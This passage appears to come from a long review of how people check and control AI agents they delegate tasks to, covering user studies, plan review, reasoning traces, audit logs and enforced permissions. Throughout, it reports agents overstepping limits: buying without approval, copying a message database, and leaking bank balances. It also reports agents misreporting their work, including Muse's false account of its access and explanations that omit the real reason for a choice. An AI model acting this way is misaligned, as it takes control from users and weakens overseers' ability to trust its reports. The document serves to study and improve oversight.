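The 23 categories do not include "misread the request". As in the gym case, users see what an agent did but not how it interpreted the request.

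Complaints that agents ask too little outnumber complaints that they ask too much by more than three to one (276 to 81). These counts don't measure how often each problem happens, because a needless question takes only a few seconds to answer and few people would write a post about it. The number of posts about a failure was also unrelated to how many people in a later survey had experienced it.

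That survey covered 73 people who delegate to agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. Mittal and colleagues first asked them to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Participants then each read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories, and recognised many more failures than they had recalled. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody in the survey had mentioned it unprompted. People who check an agent's plan only against their memory of past failures will probably overlook problems they would recognise if the interface listed them.

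Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (0 would mean no relation, and −1 exactly opposite rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking.

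Participants gave opinions about written scenarios and did not have to find failures in a plan or a log, so the correlation does not measure how often people miss serious failures. Familiarity may also explain part of the correlation, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible. People can report only the failures they noticed, so when just one of 14 participants reported experiencing an agent exposing private information, it could mean that such exposure is rare or that it usually goes unnoticed.

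Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces help users examine the agent's interpretation before it starts work, and flag where it departs from what users expect. For consequential or underspecified tasks, they suggest an interactive dry run that previews the whole job, much like the one Bird's agent promised for next time. They did not test whether either measure would help people notice more.

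### Plausible plans

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that already show users a plan. Magentic-UI presents a plan in ordinary language that users can change before and during the work, and Cocoa presents a list of steps that users can reorder, rewrite or delete.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In a simulated environment, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Of the participants, 121 could edit the plans and 127 had to accept them as written. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

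The third column below, calculated from the paper's averages, covers people who could not edit. The last column covers people who could neither edit nor intervene during the work.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
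| Set weekday alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Overall, people trusted the flawed plans and the sound plans at the same rate, 87%, so their approval was almost no help in telling the two apart. The flawed plans were for the three tasks that an earlier group of testers had rated as riskier, so one might have expected readers to be more suspicious of them.

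He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people, but a delegator could not fairly be expected to catch all of the flaws. The currency plan put both exchanges in one step, and the software could perform only one action per step, so it dropped one exchange. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a person reading the plan for its meaning would have found both exchanges there. The credit-card plan was flawed but usually led to the right result, so many people who trusted it were right. The repair booking is better evidence of misplaced trust, since 94% trusted a plan that worked less than half the time.

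The trip to Japan shows a failure of exposure instead. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Like Bird's agent, it made this important choice only after starting the work. When participants could watch and override each step, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. This was the only task in which involving people while the agent worked significantly improved the result.

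Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not intervene later. The formula for catching misreadings doesn't count the damage a reviewer does by "correcting" a good plan. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans contain a misreading, and a reviewer fixes three of them but spoils five of the 90 good ones. There are now two more bad plans than before, so the review was worthwhile only if the three misreadings were considerably worse than the five new mistakes.

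As in TiCoder's study, the participants worked from requests somebody else had written. In the flight task, the request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for a flight tomorrow. In the experiment, a plan to fly tomorrow counts as sound, but a real delegator would know whether "tomorrow" was a slip. People may do better with their own errands because they know what they want, or they may do worse because they read their own assumptions into the plan.

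### Choices shown without the alternatives

Reviewing one step at a time leaves less to read at once, but a clear description of a step can still omit why the agent chose it. Sabouri and colleagues had eight people work out a food warehouse's restocking costs with an agent in Microsoft Excel. The agent paused at every step, described it in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed. Participants liked this, but one pointed out that when there were several options, the agent did not explain its choice. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions. Four said the display showed the changed values but not the calculations, which they could find only by clicking through the cells.

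Suppose a step reads "Calculate the order from last month's sales". This is accurate and easy to understand, but a reader who hasn't thought of using the yearly average will see nothing to question. Adding a short clause, "the yearly average would give an order 40% larger", shows that there was a choice and that it matters. All eight participants said they wanted something like a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should be questioning.

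Five of the eight also hesitated to correct mistakes they noticed, because they couldn't predict what else an edit would change. Sabouri and colleagues then built a fuller agent, PISTA, that shows the formulas, answers questions about each step, and keeps the old version of the work beside the edited one. In a trial with 16 people, they report, participants found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. The trial was small, but the result makes sense for spreadsheets, where a finished cell shows a number but not how the agent reached it.

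People have a harder time checking an ordinary agent as it works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most described the running record of the agent's work as illegible. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said, "I basically trust it."

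Pu and colleagues addressed this with Sidecar, a side panel in which a second assistant reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. In a trial with 16 people, Sidecar helped participants notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also spent 13% of their waiting time on unrelated activities, instead of 35%. However, their mental workload was higher, especially when the panel showed questions several steps ahead of the agent. Sidecar also offered suggestions and a place to chat, and the trial could not separate the effects of these features from those of the list. A language model writes the list, so it can leave out a decision.

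### When more explanation makes people worse

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some products show this *reasoning trace* to users, who might look there for the agent's interpretation of their request. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found that traces hindered people's problem solving, although they had expected traces to help.

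The researchers gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in law-school admission tests, along with a chat assistant to consult. One group saw only the assistant's answers. A second saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the assistants averaged five correct answers out of ten, so participants could not do well by simply copying the answers.

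People who saw summaries solved no more problems than people who saw only answers, but they trusted the assistant more and found it more appealing to use. People who saw full traces did worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and the full-trace group did so most. The overestimation was linked more to how appealing people found the interaction than to how much they trusted the assistant. This fits the idea that people mistake text that is pleasant to read for text they have understood.

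The result for summaries is easier to interpret than the result for full traces, because both groups in that comparison used GPT-5. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so the group that saw full traces used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the smaller model's traces may still have been harder to follow than GPT-5's. This group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Solving a puzzle also differs from checking a request, because a delegator already knows what they want and might spot "the user wants everything deleted" in a long trace without following the rest of the reasoning.

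A person checking an agent's reasoning trace for a misreading has to find the line that shows it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups of participants rated four kinds of trace: the raw output of the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that output, explanations written afterwards, and algorithm-generated reasoning that was guaranteed to be correct. The raw traces received the lowest ratings for interpretability on every scale. A summary is easier to read than a full trace, but it may leave out evidence that the agent misread the request.

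### Messages the recipient cannot read

Even a short, accurate message is useless as a check if the delegator can't tell what it refers to. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, trace this to a difference in what the two sides have seen. The delegator has seen their messages, the files they supplied and the agent's earlier replies. The agent has also seen its *private context*, which includes the tools it used and their results, its notes, and any summaries carried over from earlier sessions.

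A reply has an information gap if it contains an expression that the delegator cannot interpret from the reply and everything else they have seen. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that a method had failed on legal documents exactly as "R07" predicted. R07 was the number a search tool had given to a paper, and the person who asked for the work had never seen it, so the sentence could be true and still mean nothing to them. A confirmation screen that gives Emily only the number of a dashboard has the same gap.

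Jiang and colleagues had eight current models work on two research projects and two business projects, each with 15 scripted messages from a requester. Another language model judged each reply by listing the questions a requester would need answered to understand it, then looking for the answers in the reply and in *R*. A reply failed if any question had no answer, if it was in the wrong language, or if it did not answer the request. On 300 replies that five people had also labelled, the judging model's verdict matched the majority's 82% of the time.

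Of the 480 replies, 54% failed. The rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. The failed replies had these faults, often more than one at a time:

| Fault | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|
| Refers to material the requester has not seen | 46.1% |
| Uses a label that the agent made up during the work | 42.2% |
| Does not answer the request | 28.3% |
| Leaves a technical term unexplained | 23.6% |
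| Is in the wrong language | 6.6% |
| Leaves out background that the reply depends on | 1.6% |

The replies that followed the most work were the hardest to use. After three or more rounds of tool use, 70% failed, compared with 48% when the agent had used no tools. An agent names its files, settings and test runs as it works, and more than half of the made-up labels had first appeared in its own files, saved notes or commands. The longer it works, the more of these names it can use when it replies to the delegator.

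These replies reported on finished work, but a question or a revised plan in the middle of a long job could easily have the same fault. One of the made-up labels in the study was "crn_hierbm25_L". If an agent asked "Shall I continue with crn_hierbm25_L?", the restatement would be honest and exact, but the delegator could not object to it without knowing what the label meant.

Telling the models that the user had not seen their work hardly helped. At 256 points in the projects, the failure rate was 52% without the notice and 50% with it. Giving them a list of requirements worked better, reducing the failure rate to 43%. They had to answer the latest message first, then give what they had done, the result, the next step and where to find the evidence, and they had to define every name the user had not seen. Having a second model with the full record of the work rewrite the finished reply to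 the same requirements reduced the failure rate to 36%. Five people who compared original and rewritten replies without knowing which was which also found the rewrites easier to use.

An automated check against the record found that errors and omissions fell from 1.41 per reply to 1.13 after rewriting, although rewriting could have introduced new ones. The rewritten replies still averaged about one error or omission each, so a message can be easy to read and still be wrong. The requesters were also scripted and could not ask what R07 was, as a real delegator could by sending another message and waiting again.

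### Approval by habit and at the wrong level

After judging plans for half an hour, a participant in He and colleagues' study wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People who have to approve an agent's steps all day have even more reason to stop reading. If each prompt takes five seconds to read and one in 200 is harmful, a user spends about 17 minutes reading for every harmful step they could stop. When the errors are small, it is sensible to click "approve" without reading, but the harmful prompt may look like the other 199.

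How often users approve an agent's requests is weak evidence of whether they read them. Suppose that 95 of 100 prompts are harmless. A perfect reader approves 95 and someone who reads nothing approves all 100, so their approval rates are nearly the same. They differ in how often they refuse the five harmful prompts, which a company can measure only if it knows which prompts those were. Experimenters can know this because they plant the mistakes themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, participants trusted sound and flawed plans equally often, and people who judged formal specifications in a study by Siu and colleagues also leaned towards approval, although neither group had time to form a habit with a familiar product.

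In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced an agent's failure were more willing to delegate again than people who had only imagined one. They may have learned to limit the damage or got used to it. One participant discarded all the agent's changes and redid the work by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious.

Users can avoid repeated prompts by giving a standing permission, but then they approve actions they have not seen. One user of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, had a permission set to "Always", which let the agent accept a $600 offer. A standing permission covers a type of action at any price, unless it includes a price limit. Suppose someone wants at least $700 for a bicycle and has an agent deal with the buyers. The seller could give approval at several levels.

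| What the seller approves | What the approval leaves to the agent |
|---|---|
| "Tell Dana that I accept her offer of $600" | Almost nothing |
| "Accept any offer of $700 or more until Sunday" | Which buyer to choose, and terms such as delivery |
| "Always allow replies to buyers" | The price, and whether a reply may close the sale |

A seller who chose "Always" might have been thinking of questions about the size of the frame. They read the words correctly and knew what they wanted, but the prompt didn't include a price, so they had no misreading to notice. Choosing the row with a price limit takes a little more thought at the start, but the seller then gets no prompts about offers of $700 or more.

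Approval can also be too detailed. A user who confirms each changed cell in a spreadsheet may never see that the agent has taken its figures from the wrong month. People who tried Sabouri and colleagues' first agent found many small steps tedious and large bundles hard to check. PISTA therefore groups routine operations and pauses when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest that users oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of approving each action. An agent selling the bicycle would then answer questions about the frame without consulting the user, but stop when a buyer offers less than $700 or wants the bicycle delivered.

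## Whether the agent acts on the interpretation it stated

An agent may do something else even after the delegator has carefully read and approved a correct restatement of the request. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes Annica Benning's experience with Instinct, an agent that people instruct through their phone's messages app. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It picked one and sent her a link to approve it. She says she never did, but an email arrived confirming that the agent had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

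An approval link implies that the agent will wait for an answer. Benning's agent may have planned to wait and then departed from that plan. Or the link may have had no influence on what the agent did next, in which case the restatement never governed its behaviour. An agent can also fail after the work, by misdescribing in its report what it did.

Users can notice some of this. Departures from the expected course and false accounts of the work together made up more than a fifth of the failures that Mittal and colleagues counted on Reddit. It is harder to notice when an agent's restatement has no influence on what it does, because its actions may happen to match its restatements for months.

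### Comparing the record with the plan

*Conformance checking* comes from process mining, a field that uses computer logs to study how organisations carry out their work. It compares a log with a model of how the work should go and finds where the two differ. For an agent, the approved plan can serve as the model.

Suppose a user approves a five-step plan to cancel some unused subscriptions, but the agent cancels them before asking for confirmation. The checker matches as many steps as possible between the plan and the record of the agent's actions, without reordering either.

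| Approved plan | Recorded action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the subscriptions | Find the subscriptions | Match |
| Open the cancellation pages | Open the cancellation pages | Match |
| Ask the user to confirm | – | Skipped |
| Cancel | Cancel | Match |
| – | Ask the user to confirm | Added |
| Save the receipts | Save the receipts | Match |

A step taken at the wrong time appears twice, once as skipped and once as added. A simple score is

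fitness = 1 − mismatches / (steps in the plan + steps in the record),

which is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for sequences with nothing in common. Here it is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. But an agent that opened the cancellation pages twice and forgot the receipts would also score 0.8. One user has lost some receipts, and the other has lost any say in the cancellation. The checker therefore also needs firm rules, such as "confirmation comes before cancellation", and has to treat any breach as a failure whatever the score.

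Checking only the result would miss the problem if the user did want those subscriptions cancelled. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which users often regretted delegating after an agent overstepped its authority, even when they rated the result a success.

The comparison needs a record kept by software that the agent can't edit, such as the gym's booking system in Bird's case. Each entry has to name what the agent acted on, because "cancel" alone would match the plan even if the agent cancelled the wrong subscription. The record also has to include waiting. Ferreira proposes judging whole episodes of behaviour, including waiting and deliberate restraint, but an ordinary log of tool calls contains neither. If the plan is in everyday prose, a person or a model also has to interpret which recorded actions count as "check with the user".

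Some departures from the plan are sensible. If a cancellation page is down, the agent has to do something the plan didn't cover. It could write a revised plan for the checker to use, but if it can do this without approval, it can always change the plan to match its actions.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the agent followed its plan. The five steps are an ordinary way to cancel a subscription, so the agent might have taken them without consulting the plan.

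### Changing the restatement

An *intervention test* can show whether the restatement affects what the agent does. If the agent with the shared folder has written "I'll move the finished projects to the archive," the tester pauses it and makes three copies of its state. The first copy stays as it is. In the second, the tester changes the sentence to "I'll delete the drafts that have a newer version" but leaves the user's request and everything else unchanged. In the third, the tester rewords the original sentence without changing its meaning. The tester then runs each copy many times on a test folder, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

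If the restatement governs what the agent does, the second copy will delete drafts and the other two will archive projects. The size of the effect is

P(deletes drafts | edited restatement) − P(deletes drafts | original restatement).

If the agent deleted drafts in 45 of 50 runs with the edited sentence and in 5 of 50 with the original, the effect would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An effect near zero would mean that the sentence the delegator approved had almost no bearing on the work. The reworded copy checks that the agent is responding to the sentence's meaning and not just to any change in wording.

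The edited sentence has to be a reading that the request allows, because an agent would be right to ignore one that it doesn't, such as "I'll delete the whole folder." The test can't show that the restatement is complete, because an agent may follow the sentence about drafts and still be influenced by something it never wrote down. Few delegators could run this test themselves, since it means stopping the agent and editing its text, but a developer could run it and publish the results.

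### New explanations with old code

In a related experiment, Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited the request instead of the restatement. They gave six models from mid-2025 a set of 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and made up to ten successive edits to each problem. One series deleted words, another swapped key words such as "max" and "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with jargon. They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. After a swap from "max" to "min", passing those tests is a bad sign, because the program solves the original problem instead of the edited one.

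About 46% of programs still passed the old tests after swaps of this kind. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, which is generous, since a broken program would also fail those tests. When they replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 34%. The name apparently steered the models towards the familiar solution even when the description called for a different one. A delegator who checked a paraphrase of the description would have had no reason to consider the name.

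The researchers also compared the models' written explanations before and after the edits by measuring the distance between their embeddings. A distance of 0 means the same wording, and they judged that explanations more than about 0.30 apart read as noticeably different. More than half of the explanations that differed by at least 0.30 still came with code that passed the original tests. The researchers interpreted this as the models writing explanations as if the task had changed while reusing the old method.

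This is good evidence that a new explanation doesn't establish new behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the explanations were false. Hiding the function's name doesn't change the task, yet it moved the median explanation by about 0.24, so much of the shift could be in the wording. Some of the jargon may not have changed the task either. In the paper's main example, the task is to count the unbroken runs of non-space "characters" in a text. If "characters" becomes "graphemes" or "morphemes", a program that splits the text at the spaces arguably still gives the right answer. One model repeated the new word in its explanation, writing "non-space characters (morphemes)", and then produced the usual program.

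The experiment also used LeetCode problems, which have well-known solutions that the models had probably seen in training. An agent running errands could plausibly fall back on a standard routine in the same way, but this experiment can't show how often that happens. It also didn't test an intervention, which would require changing an explanation to see whether the code changed with it.

### Reasoning that leaves out the deciding factor

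Researchers call a model's explanation *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer. They can test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model first answers B, then switches to C and defends it without mentioning the professor, its explanation has left out the only thing that changed between the two prompts.

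The same thing could happen in a delegated task. An agent looking for a hotel might choose one because a web page labels it "top pick", then justify the choice by its location. The location may well be good, so every sentence of the explanation could be true, but the delegator would still not learn why the agent chose that hotel.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) review earlier research in *HANSEL* and report that even highly capable models may give explanations that do not reflect the process behind their behaviour. In their example, a shopping agent's summary describes a product that meets every condition, but the agent never applied the right filters and missed another product that qualified.

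Written reasoning is still worth reading for warning signs. If a trace contains "the user wants everything deleted", the delegator should stop the agent, even if the agent might not have acted on that sentence. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the agent will act as intended.

### Reports that conflict with the record

An agent's account of its own work is also generated text, and sometimes other evidence contradicts it. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* recounts a test by Jason Aten, a writer for Inc. He had been texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhone when Muse suggested the subject would make a good article. He had never given it permission to read his messages. Muse told him that its Mac app had read the incoming notifications and passed them to the phone app, and that it had no access to his chat histories.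 Aten then found that Muse was copying a local database of his messages and had reached row 187,462.

The sync record is hard to reconcile with Muse's claim that it had no access to the histories. The notifications may still have prompted the suggestion, since Muse could have used both sources. It is still unclear how Muse got access to the histories, and the account comes from one writer. Without the sync record, though, the writer would have had only a plausible technical explanation from the agent whose conduct he was questioning.

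A report can also describe something that never happened. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee who received two bank balances from Muse along with his usual fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else. A Meta spokesman said that many of the messages employees had flagged as possible mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, made up by the model. The employee couldn't tell from the message whether the balances were someone else's or invented. A record of which accounts the agent had opened would have helped to settle the question.

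Products differ in how much evidence they give users of what the agent does. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* compares Instinct with Muse and OpenAI's Dots. All three work in a private browser, but Instinct doesn't let users watch it live, so they have less to check the agent's account against.

### Evidence from the run

A complete record of an agent's steps can be hard to use because many of them don't help explain its answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents. The runs averaged about 12 steps, but only about three were needed to trace how the agent had reached its answer. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and searches that found nothing useful.

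After the agent finishes, their system, HANSEL, gives a language model the request, the answer and the log, and the model selects the pages and details that the answer relied on. HANSEL then reopens those pages, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. In one run, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park. Someone who didn't know the area couldn't tell this from the street address the agent returned, but the reopened page showed the wrong place in the search box. The user could correct it there and keep the other filters.

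HANSEL links the answer as a whole to a few pages, without matching each claim to its source. It can also be informative when there are no pages to show. One agent, asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum, noted that it was "answering using domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so the user could tell that the agent hadn't looked it up.

In a test of the system, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. They could see the full log in both.

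| | Chat display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when they got the right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort, when they got the right answer (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Right answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. A trial this small could easily miss a modest gain. People saved time partly because they no longer had to repeat the agent's work. Half of those who got the right answer using HANSEL finished without leaving it, compared with two of 42 who used the chat display.

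The rise in confidence is a concern because participants using HANSEL still failed to reach the right answer in nine of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong. Some accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct. Participants also had a researcher watching and instructions to submit correct answers, so people at home would probably check less.

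HANSEL relies on a language model to choose the evidence. It found 182 of the 211 pages that human annotators considered relevant and added 45 that they did not. HANSEL loads live pages, so a price may have changed since the agent saw it. A saved copy would be better evidence of what the agent saw, but the user couldn't correct a search on it.

### Restatements that software enforces

These checks matter less if the agent can't act outside its restatement. Signed mandates impose this limit on some payments, and the same idea works elsewhere. If the software turns the approved restatement into rules and checks every action against them, the agent can't break those rules, even if it understood the request differently from how it restated it. For example, an email tool that accepts only the five addresses the user approved will block a sixth, however the agent has understood "the team".

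Meta describes a similar arrangement for Muse. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but a separate component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Users can let an agent read but not change things, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

An instruction alone gives less assurance than a technical block. The Hindustan Times reviewer asked Dots to help cancel some subscriptions but not to press the unsubscribe button. Dots behaved well, opening the right pages and waiting for the reviewer to click, but the reviewer was relying on it to follow the instruction. A product could instead block the agent from pressing that button.

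Enforcement suits tasks where every consequential action passes through software that can stop it and the limits concern things software can compare, such as recipients, amounts, dates and folders. Payments, bookings, file permissions and database changes often meet both conditions, but many tasks meet them only in part.

| Task | What software can enforce | What still depends on the agent's reading |
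|---|---|---|
| Cancel unused subscriptions | Only the services on the approved list, and only after confirmation | Which services belong on the list |
| Book a quiet hotel | The city, the dates and the maximum price | Whether the hotel is quiet |
| Send a tactful refusal | The recipient, and no sending before approval | Whether the letter is tactful |
| Research a medical question | Which sources the agent may open | Whether the report answers the question |

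As with signed payments, the rules have to cover every way of reaching the same result. Benning thinks Instinct sent no approval link for the bikini because it sends them for credit card purchases, and she was paying with store credit. If she is right, the check applied only to one payment method, though she had reason to think it applied to all purchases.

A rule can also hold without fully protecting the user. Mint describes another user, the chief executive Shane Mac, who gave one of his Grok Bot agents read-only access to his bank accounts. The agent couldn't move his money, but it confused groups with similar names and posted a screenshot of his balances in his company's team chat. The read-only limit didn't restrict where the agent could send what it read. A rule that bank data may go only to Mac would have blocked a post to any group.
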